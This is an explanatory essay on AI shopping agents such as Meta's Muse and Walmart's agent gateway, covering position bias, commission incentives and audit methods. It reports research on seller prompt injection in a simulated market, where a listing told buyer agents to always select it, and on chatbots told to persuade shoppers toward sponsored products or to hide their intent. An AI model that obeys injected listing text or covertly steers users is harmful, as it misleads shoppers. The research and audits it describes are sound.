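Suppose a shopper asks Muse to order their usual milk. Walmart's October description and 林承志's (2026) account of the Muse connection, in *Walmart開放Muse代購，AI怎麼改變平台的競爭方式？*, give roughly this sequence.

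1. **The shopper tells Muse what they want.** Muse can ask for missing details. When Amanda Caswell, an editor at Tom's Guide, wanted a present for a husband who does a lot of yard work, Muse asked for her budget.
2. **The shopper links their Walmart account.** The first time an agent uses the Gateway, Walmart creates an Agent Profile for it, a separate identity inside the customer's account. The customer signs in to Walmart to approve the link.
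3. **Muse sends the request to the Gateway.** In this case it asks for the shopper's usual milk.
4. **Walmart finds matching products.** It can look up which milk the customer normally buys and keep the rest of their purchase history to itself.
5. **Muse shows the shopper the results.** The Gateway returns products and a way to buy them, and Muse presents these in the chat.
6. **The shopper approves the order.** Walmart then handles the payment, and the agent never sees the card number.

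Walmart planned to introduce the profiles within a month of the October announcement. By default, customers have to approve every order, but they can instead let an agent spend up to a limit. Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples. Rijo points out that Walmart didn't say whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month. With a $50 limit, an agent that places one order a day could spend $50 a month if the limit is monthly, or $1,500 if it applies to each order or each day.

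Walmart may also ask customers to confirm orders within the limit, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). The limits may not matter much yet with Muse, because Meta's agent still asks the user to approve each purchase, as 林承志 notes. Customers can cut off an agent's access at any time. Walmart also promised that agents would get the same prices as people.

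Withholding the purchase history protects the shopper's privacy to some extent, because Muse can find out which milk they drink without seeing what they buy at the pharmacy counter. This protection weakens as the agent places more orders. After ordering 30 of a shopper's usual products, it has information about all 30, even if Walmart never shares the purchase history.

It also means Muse can't use the full history to improve its own choice. Caswell found that her husband already owned some of the suggested presents. A complete list of past purchases might have prevented this if he bought them at Walmart.

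### Who picks the list

The fourth step gives Walmart a great deal of influence. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, objects that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. Even if Muse chooses carefully and honestly, it can't recommend a jacket that Walmart has left off the list. Shoppers who ask Meta's agent for help may not realise that Walmart has already narrowed the choice.

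In Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*, the Walmart executive Daniel Danker argues that the company appears often in ChatGPT and Gemini because of its range, prices and delivery speed. His explanation doesn't cover Muse. He wants outside agents to work with Walmart's own agent so that Walmart isn't "invisible on the customer's journey". This explains why the arrangement suits Walmart, but not why a shopper should trust the list.

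A better defence is that shops have always chosen which products to show customers. Walmart's website also ranks products by a method customers can't inspect, so a person who searches it directly is relying on Walmart's selection too. Walmart also has more information than Muse about what is in stock.

This seems right but incomplete, because a person on the website can sort the jackets by price, change the filters and keep scrolling. Whether Muse can do anything similar depends on how many products the Gateway returns and whether an agent can ask for more, and Walmart's public descriptions don't cover either. Suppose 300 jackets meet the request, the Gateway returns ten and Muse recommends three. Walmart would have removed 290 jackets before Meta's model received any results, and Muse would have removed only seven.

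The objection would also matter less if Muse could compare lists from many competing shops, because it could then choose a better selection from elsewhere over a poor one from Walmart. But Muse can't access Amazon, so it can't make the comparison that many American shoppers would want first.

### Looking for a missing product

Shoppers can test a tool's sources by checking whether it finds a product they already know. For example, a shopper can pick a hooded puffer jacket that costs $160 and confirm on the shop's own site that it is in stock at that price today. They then ask the tool for a hooded puffer jacket under $200, without naming the one they picked.

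If the jacket doesn't appear, the shopper can repeat the request in several new chats, as in the name-swap test. A tool that showed the jacket half the time would have about a 1 in 32 chance of leaving it out of all five of five chats, so five misses are reasonable evidence that something more than chance is keeping it out.

The next step is to ask for the jacket by its exact name and shop. What comes back narrows down the explanation:

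- **The tool finds it at the right price.** The source probably contains the jacket, and the tool either misread the request or ranked the jacket too low.
- **The tool finds it at an old price.** The record is out of date. If the old price was above $200, that alone could explain the omission.
- **The tool can't find it but shows other products from the same shop.** The shop's feed may be incomplete, or the jacket may be too new for a saved copy of the site.
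- **The tool never shows anything from that shop.** The shop may have blocked the tool, or it may not have joined the catalogue.

The first result is the least certain, because naming the jacket can prompt the chatbot to run an ordinary web search that it would not have run for the general request. The jacket may still be missing from the catalogue behind the carousel. Asking the chatbot why it left the jacket out is less useful, since it may give a plausible reason without any record of what its search returned. An auditor can learn more by repeating the test with 20 or 30 known products from different kinds of shop. If the missing products come mostly from shops that don't advertise with Meta, for example, Meta's advertising catalogue becomes a likely source of the recommendations.

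## How a language model chooses among products

A catalogue may hold hundreds of suitable jackets, but a carousel has room for only a few. Shopping tools typically narrow the choice in two stages. First, search software called a retrieval system picks out a shortlist of products that seem to match the request. A language model then reads the shortlist, chooses which products to recommend and ranks them. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a study of how sellers manipulate such systems, describes the same design in AI search engines generally.

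A model may pass over a shortlisted jacket for a reason unrelated to the jacket itself, such as its place in the list. Researchers have studied how models choose from a shortlist in detail, because they can give any model a list of products and record what it picks.

In its comments on the March test and its announcements of shopping mode, Meta doesn't explain how it ranks products. Willison's list of Meta AI's tools includes a catalogue search whose results the model could read, which would fit the two-stage design. But Meta could also use older ranking software to order the cards and the language model only to write the reasons. The experiments on this question all tested other systems.

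### A randomised mock shop

Real shops tend to put popular products at the top of the page, so when a model picks the top one, it is hard to tell whether it was responding to the product's position or its quality. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) separated the two by building a mock shop and randomizing the order of the products.

The shop showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers took the products from Amazon and ran the experiment in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. A model received a screenshot of the page and an instruction to buy a good product for someone with no particular requirements. It then put one product in the cart and explained its choice.

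In each trial, the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also assigned three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement from the shop) and a warning that only a few were left. The main experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded between 3,756 and 3,953 choices from each.

To estimate how much each feature mattered, the researchers fitted a standard formula from economics, the conditional logit:

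P(i) = exp(βx_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j)

- **P(i)** is the probability that the model picks product i.
- **x_i** is a list of numbers describing product i as it appears on the page, such as its price, its rating and whether it is in the top row (1 if so, 0 if not).
- **β** is a list of weights, one for each of those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the product's score, βx_i.
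- **exp** is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number.
- **Σ_j** means adding up over every product j on the page, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The researchers know what was on each page and what the model bought, so they can look for the weights that best explain the purchases. They also give each product its own constant, which covers things like the brand.

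Suppose eight jackets are equal in every way and position has no effect. All eight have the same score, so each has a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. Now suppose that being first in the list adds 0.7 to a jacket's score. Since exp(0.7) is about 2.01 and exp(0) is 1, the first jacket's probability becomes 2.01 / (2.01 + 7), or about 22%. The other seven fall to about 11% each. If the model already picked a jacket 90% of the time, adding 0.7 to its score would raise its probability only to about 95%.

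### What moved the models' choices

The table shows how changing one thing about a product affects its chance of selection, starting from 10%. The researchers reported the figures for the tags and the rating, and those for the row and the price follow from their published estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the second row to the first | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
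| Add the "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Cut the price by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Add the "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as most shoppers would. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured products in the top row, even though the row gives no information about the product. With GPT-4.1, a seller who moved up a row could raise the price by 91% without losing sales, and with Claude Sonnet 4 by 113%. If the same held for jackets, GPT-4.1 would be as likely to buy a $172 jacket in the top row as an identical $90 one below it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the equivalent price for the top-row jacket would be only about $105.

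The best position also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Placing it in the top left corner, where a person might expect the best result, raised the rate only half as much.

When the researchers told the models to ignore position, it made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's weight for the top row fell from 0.66 to 0.42. Favouring the top of a page can be sensible, because search software usually puts better matches first, and nobody had told the models that the order was random. But if they had been using position as a deliberate clue to quality, the instruction should have had more effect.

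The researchers also replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, much like the data in a merchant's feed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third, so the page layout wasn't the cause of these preferences either.

Specific instructions worked much better. When the instruction also told the models to prioritise price, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by 81% with Claude Sonnet 4, 101% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 165% with GPT-4.1. Without that instruction, the increase for GPT-4.1 was about 18%. The "Overall Pick" tag also lost most of its effect, but a product's position still had some influence.

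When only one product met a stated budget, colour or brand requirement, most of the models never chose wrongly, and Claude Sonnet 4's worst result was a 3.8% failure rate on colours. They were less reliable when all eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4o failed to pick that product in 72% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always picked it. The models sometimes gave strange explanations for their mistakes, such as rejecting the cheapest product because its low price might be a display error.

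### Newer models and more reasoning

The models in the main experiment are now old. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster by the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues), names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports the same general pattern: the effect of a product's position differs between models, a sponsored tag makes them less likely to choose a product, and the shop's endorsement makes them much more likely to choose it.

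The marketing site Agile Brand Guide gives figures from the revised study in *Agent Visibility Is Model-Dependent*. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in about 45% of fitness-watch trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose it in about 77%. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, the same watch's share fell from 25% to 6%. GPT-5.1 also least favoured the position that GPT-4.1 had most favoured. The newer models had become more competent, almost never failing the simple tests with one clearly better product, but their choices had not become more alike.

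Even a small update can change which products a model chooses. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the weight on the top row rose from −0.07 to 0.59, and some products' shares fell by about 25 percentage points. An audit of a shopping tool may therefore be out of date as soon as the company changes the model.

Later studies suggest that position matters less when a model reasons more, meaning it writes out more intermediate steps before answering. Allouah and colleagues had left out reasoning models because these respond more slowly. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared them with data on human shoppers. The models inspected more listings than people did and were less likely to skip a listing because it ranked low. They were least likely to inspect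 listings in the middle. Position affected which product they chose mainly at low reasoning effort.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar benefit from reasoning when models answered questions from several documents. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that reasoning helps beyond one mock shop.

An average across models can hide one model's strong bias toward products listed first. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested several models on lists of five hotels. On average, the models were only 3.7 percentage points less likely to recommend the fifth hotel than the first. Order made little difference for most of them, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

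It would help to know how much reasoning Meta AI does before the cards appear. Meta's help page lists Shopping beside the Instant and Thinking modes, but the names don't show which one Shopping is closer to.

### How models compare with people

Human shoppers also respond to position, ratings and labels, so a fair test must measure whether models respond more. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same kind of choice, between two similar products on separate pages of a mock shop. In some trials they added a sentence under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran more than 80,000 trials.

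The models responded much more strongly than the people to almost everything. A higher rating made people about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, which could be due to chance. For 15 of the 17 models, the increase was between roughly 21 and 81 points. The added sentences shifted people's choices by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 31. When the two products had the same price and rating, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 62 points. The most persuasive sentence falsely presented the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site.

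Cherep and colleagues treat all of this as bias, which seems too harsh for some of it. Choosing the cheaper of two equally rated products is reasonable when the shopper has stated no preferences. The people may also have had good reasons to disregard a small difference in rating. Choosing a product because of an unsupported sentence is harder to defend, because any seller can write one.

The size of a difference also had little effect on the models' choices. In a follow-up with six models, even doubling the price had only a modest effect. A model like this might pass over a much better jacket to save a few dollars, and a shopper would see only that it had picked the cheaper one.

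The effect of order varied even more than in the eight-product shop. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product it viewed almost every time. When the two products had equal ratings, 12 of the other models significantly favoured the one they viewed second. In many models, order had a stronger effect when the prices matched too, so it seems to act partly as a tie-breaker. Breaking ties this way does little harm to the shopper, who gets an equally good product either way, but it matters a lot to the seller who loses the sale.

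This experiment included two of Meta's models, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. When ratings were equal, Maverick was 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper product, the strongest price effect of any model. The added sentences shifted its choices by only 1 to 10 points, and order had no significant effect. Scout favoured the first product by 23 points in the original pairs, but not when the ratings matched.

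### Taking the first offer

A shopping agent that deals with several merchants may receive their offers one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market at Microsoft. Some AI agents acted for customers, and others for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that served a certain dish and had outdoor seating. It searched for candidates, messaged them, received offers and paid for one.

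The agents took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never took the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The most balanced result was GPT-4.1's with contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The researchers conclude that the agents settled for the first acceptable offer without really comparing it with the others. A business in such a market would gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price.

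The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. Position had a strong effect in Allouah and colleagues' shop, but the agents here saw short text descriptions and could ask questions before paying, so the two experiments measured rather different decisions.

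Customers did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total benefit, measured as the value of fully satisfied requests minus the prices paid, fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. An order that missed any requirement counted as having no value. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suspect that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. If so, a good retrieval stage can improve the outcome as well as save time. When the three best matches were already selected, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

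This problem affects a carousel less because the tool can collect all the candidates before the model chooses. It matters more for Muse, which can visit shops one after another. An agent that checks Walmart first might never reach a better jacket elsewhere.

### When sellers rewrite their listings

The model reads text that sellers write, so sellers can try to influence its choice. Some of these attempts are harmless. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 act for a seller and suggest a better title for one of the eight products, using only the product's real features. They ran 200 trials with the old title and 200 with the new one.

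With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the most successful edit was a new title for an Aothia desk mat. It put "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front and raised the mat's share of purchases by 21.8 percentage points. The same edit gained about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no clear effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all categories, the average gain was 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the model, and three quarters of the edits made no significant difference. According to Agile Brand Guide's account of the revised study, some edits backfired.

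A clearer title can help shoppers too, since someone who wants a waterproof mat is more likely to get one. But a seller can also write for the model alone. *E-GEO* (2025), a set of tests for rewriting product descriptions, includes one instruction to use rare words more often and another to use whatever style language models rank highly. Both require the rewriting model to keep the facts the same, so any gain in rank would come from the wording alone.

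Other sellers may lie. In *SCI-Defense*, researchers edited the listing for a valve hose, a car part, to include a made-up story about a buyer who compared the hose with named rivals and found them worse. The hose moved from tenth place to first.

In the simulated market, Bansal and colleagues tested false awards, invented customer reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injection, which is text a seller disguises as an instruction to the model. One restaurant's description included an instruction that customers' agents must always select it. Prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business when GPT-4o or one of two small open models did the buying. The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a fake emergency warning about rival restaurants had some effect on Gemini.

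*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures such effects as a price, which would make them easier to compare. It changes the price of a product with a persuasive phrase until the model is equally likely to choose that product or a rival without the phrase. If a jacket labelled "best seller" can cost $20 more before the model is equally likely to choose the rival, the label is worth $20 to the seller, and the shopper could lose up to that much.

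Using a more resistant model is the defence with the best support in these experiments, although a model that resists one set of tricks may not resist the next. Stating a preference can also help. When Cherep and colleagues told models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the persuasive sentences lost nearly all their effect. When told that the user did trust them, the models followed the sentences almost every time. *SCI-Defense* proposes a filter that looks for the structure of a persuasive argument in a listing. Such a filter has to leave honest descriptions alone, which could be difficult because honest sellers also explain why their jackets are better.

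### How far this applies to Meta's tool

None of these experiments tested Meta's shopping research tool. The Llama 4 results come closest, but Meta AI now runs on Muse Spark. Maverick's resistance to persuasive sentences is weak evidence about Muse Spark, because a single upgrade changed the choices of Claude and GPT so much.

A mock shop is also simpler than a real one. It offers two or eight products, all with complete records, to a model that knows almost nothing about the shopper. Meta AI may have access to the shopper's location, inferred gender and years of Instagram activity. A strong personal signal might overwhelm the effect of position, much as the instruction to prioritise price overwhelmed the effect of the shop's endorsement.

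The models in these experiments made the final choice and bought one product, while Meta's tool showed several cards to a shopper who could compare them and decide. If a position effect moves a jacket from first place to third, the shopper can still buy it, but the same effect might push a jacket on the last card out of the carousel altogether. People also tend to favour the first results they see, so the shopper may add a second position effect to the model's.

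Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) compares seven AI systems, including one called Muse that may be a Meta model. It gave each system requests in 161 categories, mostly software and services, with six wordings of each request. All seven had the same favourite in 28 categories, but Muse named the payment company Stripe as its first choice in only one of six answers, while five of the other systems did so in all six. In an accompanying article, Latent Space reports that models tended to recommend coding tools from their own makers, and that Muse favoured one called Muse Code. The sample is small and covers a different kind of shopping, but it suggests that Meta's models need their own tests.

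### Repeating and rewording a request

A user can check how stable a recommendation is by repeating the request. As in the name-swap test, they can start by sending the same request in several new chats, before varying it, to see how often the first jacket changes. Amplifying, which tests the recommendations of coding assistants, found that Claude's top pick differed between two identical runs 21% of the time. The figure was 30% when the second run used a Chinese translation of the prompt, so the translation accounted for only about 10 points.

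The user can then reorder the requirements, from "a puffer jacket with a hood, under $200" to "under $200, a puffer jacket that has a hood". The meaning is the same, so the top pick should change about as often as it did between identical requests. If it changes much more often, the choice depends on the phrasing, and the user has little reason to prefer the first card to the others. A stable pick isn't proof of quality, since a model that always picks the first item in an unchanging list will give the same pick every time.

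The effect of list position needs a separate test. The user copies the names, prices and main features of five recommended jackets into a new chat and asks which is best. They repeat this in four more chats, each time moving the top jacket to the bottom of the list, so that every jacket is first once. If the model's choice depends on the jacket and not its position, it will pick the same jacket all five times, and that jacket will have been first only once. If the model picks whichever jacket is first in four or five of the chats, position is probably determining its choice, because random picks would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

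This tests how the model chooses from a list the user supplies. Meta AI's product search may present the jackets to the model in another format, or other software may order the cards, so a good result doesn't rule out problems in the carousel.

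## Whether payment influences the recommendations

In March 2026, Meta would not tell Bloomberg whether it earns referral commissions on its chatbot's recommendations or whether the chatbot favours Meta's advertisers, according to Deccan Chronicle. These are separate questions, because a company can earn a commission on every product it shows and still rank them purely on merit, or favour its advertisers without earning anything from a particular sale.

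Meta does not appear to have answered either question for shopping mode. Neither Zuckerberg nor finance chief Susan Li mentioned commissions on Meta AI's recommendations in their opening remarks on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July. Zuckerberg did discuss charging businesses for the agents they use to talk to customers. He expected more of these products to work like Meta's ads, where "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them".

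He was much clearer about Muse on the next call, on 21 October. Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Most people will use Muse for free, and those who want more advanced models or heavier use can subscribe. Muse is expensive to run, and Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would work on making money from it "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with new products. Purchases through Muse already averaged more than $200, so even a 3% fee would bring in over $6 on an average order. The 3% is only an illustration, because Meta does not seem to have published a rate. It also does not seem to have said whether merchants that pay will rank above those that don't.

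Whether advertisers influence the recommendations remains an open question for both Muse and shopping mode. Shopping mode can show listings that businesses uploaded for their ads, which gives advertisers a better chance of appearing but doesn't show that they rank higher. Meta does have a reason to please advertisers. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

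Creators may have a financial interest too. In March, Meta began letting some creators on Facebook earn commissions by tagging products from Amazon and Shopee. Brands set the rates, and Meta said it would take no cut for now, according to Particle.news' *Meta Brings Native Affiliate Shopping and AI Tools to Instagram and Facebook* (2026). If shopping mode draws on such a post, the creator could profit from the recommendation even though Meta doesn't.

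### Four ways to make money from a recommendation

A chatbot company can sell labelled ads beside its answers. Advertisers pay when an ad appears or when someone clicks it. The company earns the same amount whichever product the answer recommends, so it has little direct reason to change the recommendation. It does have reasons to treat more questions as shopping questions and to keep people in the chat longer.

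A platform can also sell a place within the answer, such as a card in the carousel or a favourable sentence. This affects the recommendation directly, because a jacket whose seller has paid takes another jacket's place. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes a fairly precise way to sell such influence. Advertisers choose from a menu of prices and levels of influence, and the platform adjusts some of the model's neurons (its internal computing units) to make it recommend the brand more or less strongly. There is no evidence that Meta does this.

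Platforms have a reason to limit such placements. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of restaurants in a food court that pay to influence a chatbot's suggestions. If the chatbot becomes too pushy, customers grow frustrated and the platform may lose more than it gains, but this only discourages promotion that people notice.

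A company that earns commissions can rank products without regard to payment and add paid links afterwards. If the ranking software never receives the commission rates, they can't affect the order directly. But the company still earns more when people buy expensive products or use merchants that pay higher commissions. If it tests two versions of the software and keeps the one that earns more, the rankings could end up favouring high commissions even if nobody intended that.

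A company earns a transaction fee, like the one Meta plans for Muse, only when the shopper completes the sale through the company's own system. If every merchant pays the same percentage, the company has no reason to prefer one participating shop to another at the same price. But it would earn nothing by sending the shopper to a better jacket at a shop outside the system, or by advising them to wait for the January sales.

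### A worked example with two jackets

The following example is invented, and nothing suggests that Meta uses this formula. Suppose a tool gives each jacket a score:

score = fit + λ × commission in dollars

Fit measures how well the jacket meets the request, from 0 to 1. λ (lambda) sets how much fit the tool will give up for each dollar of commission. Jacket A costs $150 and pays a 3% commission, while jacket B costs $192 and pays 5%. Both are under the shopper's $200 limit.

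| | Fit | Commission | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket A | 0.80 | $4.50 | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Jacket B | 0.75 | $9.60 | 0.750 | 0.942 |

At λ = 0, the commission has no effect and A ranks first. At λ = 0.02, B ranks first, so the shopper first sees a slightly worse jacket that costs $42 more. The order changes when λ reaches 0.05 / 5.10, or about 0.0098.

A shopper who sees B first can't tell what λ is. The tool may have λ = 0 and score B's fit at 0.81, perhaps because B has a better hood. Or B may have been first in the list that the language model read. Seeing A first doesn't prove that the tool ignores commissions either, since A would still lead at λ = 0.005.

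An auditor could learn more from repeated comparisons of identical jackets that two shops sell at the same price but with different commissions. Fit is then equal, so a tool with λ = 0 should choose the better-paying shop about half the time. If it chose that shop in 30 of 40 such pairs, chance would be a poor explanation, because a fair coin gives 30 or more heads in 40 tosses only about once in a thousand attempts. The better-paying shops might also deliver faster, however, so following the same shops before and after one of them changes its commission would be more convincing.

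With enough data, the auditor could add commission as another feature in the choice formula from the previous section. Dividing the weight on commission by the weight on fit would then estimate λ. All of this requires knowing what each merchant pays, which shoppers usually don't know. Merchants could supply their own rates, but a thorough audit would probably need Meta's records.

### What ChatGPT and Google sell

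When OpenAI launched shopping research in November 2025, it described the results as "organic", meaning unpaid, and said it never shares users' chats with retailers. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, but OpenAI began testing them in the United States about three months later.

ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, in a separate area beneath the answer, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks*. OpenAI maintains in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads don't change the answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in The Digital Voice's *Ads are coming to ChatGPT. Do brands want in?*, it promised responses "driven by what's objectively useful, never by advertising".

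OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, reaching a revenue rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers by 31 August, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026). In September, OpenAI opened the ads to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*). It also released an app that lets American merchants on Shopify advertise their products in ChatGPT.

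OpenAI introduced Sponsored Agents alongside the Shopify app. *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Riehl, 2026) reports that a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. This formally separates ChatGPT's own answer from the sales talk, but a shopper who has just received advice from ChatGPT may not fully take into account that the next chatbot works for the advertiser.

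OpenAI may also change how it charges for ads. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reports that the company promised to let advertisers bid for an action, such as a purchase, rather than for views. OpenAI would then earn more from ads that lead to sales, much as it would with a commission, even if the ads stayed beneath the answer.

An auditor could roughly check OpenAI's promise by asking for the same jacket from several free accounts and several paid accounts without ads, then comparing the lists as in the name-swap test. If advertisers appeared much more often in the answers to free users, the promise would look doubtful. The comparison is only fair if both plans use the same model, and it can't detect a bias that affects free and paid users alike.

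In January 2026, Google began letting brands show offers within shopping comparisons in AI Mode, its chatbot-style version of Search, according to Seer Interactive's *What marketers should know about the ecommerce advertising landscape Q1 2026* (2026). A discount beside a jacket can be useful, but it can also draw attention from a better jacket without one. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that Google was also experimenting with chatbot ads. AI Mode and the Gemini app are separate products, so offers in AI Mode don't show that Gemini's recommendations contain ads.

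### Whether chatbots can steer shoppers

The best evidence on human shoppers comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue and told them they would receive their chosen book after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

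Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and showed its recommendations in a carousel. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of named books that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

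| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first in the carousel and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

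Putting sponsored books first in the carousel made little difference, and the gap between that version and the search page could be due to chance. Persuasion had a much larger effect. If the same is true of jackets, the bullet points in Meta's shopping research tool deserve at least as much scrutiny as the order of its cards.

The labels helped people identify the sponsored books but barely protected them from persuasion, and the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as they did with the search page. Only 14.6% of people in that version reported any bias. The five models did not differ significantly.

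It is less clear how much harm this did. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as the others. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest. Products that a company promotes because they earn it the most could be worse than the alternatives.

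*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which, after a gentle instruction to favour sponsors, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The 2026 study repeated the work with 12 models, running each 100 times per experiment, and got a similar main estimate.

The paper also looked for a way ordinary users could reduce sponsored recommendations. The most effective request, which was for a table, cut their rate by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side, which makes it harder for a model to leave out the cheaper flight. A shopper could ask Meta AI for a table of jackets with the price, hood and delivery cost of each. This wouldn't help if the tool had removed the best jacket before the model received the list.

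A chatbot can also steer people by the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in 40 cases with simulated shoppers. The model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions that targeted the sponsored product's strengths. Another product was better for the shopper in 24 of the cases, and in 12 of those the model chose the sponsored product after the targeted questions.

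Suppose the sponsored jacket is very warm but heavy. The chatbot asks how much warmth matters, never mentions weight, and then recommends that jacket because the shopper said warmth was important. Every recommendation in the experiment stayed within the shopper's budget, so checking a recommendation against the shopper's stated requirements could miss the problem. The experiment used simulated shoppers, who may be easier to steer than people, because people can bring up weight themselves. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with tools that ask many questions, such as ChatGPT's shopping research.

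In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the model to favour sponsors or gave it some incentive to do so. The results show that a company could steer shoppers and that many wouldn't notice, but not that Meta, OpenAI or Google does it. In the experiment on questions, mentioning the platform's commercial interest did not change any of the final choices, so telling a model that its owner earns money may not be enough to change what it recommends.

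### The case for ads

Chatbots cost a lot to run, and ads can help pay for them. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), which announced ads in 31 more countries, OpenAI argued that ads support free and low-cost access. Many people who can't afford a subscription would presumably rather see ads than lose the chatbot. Ads can also show shoppers a new shop or a discount that the chatbot's search missed.

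*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of ads inside chatbot answers, found that telling models to include ads lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. This is some evidence that ads needn't make a chatbot much worse in general, but a model can do as well as before on maths problems and still recommend the wrong product.

The economic effects are also mixed. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a better model can interpret requests more accurately and so match ads to them more profitably, which gives the company a reason to improve its free service. But a better free service also makes people less willing to pay for the version without ads, so a company that offers both may keep its cheaper plans worse than it could afford to make them.

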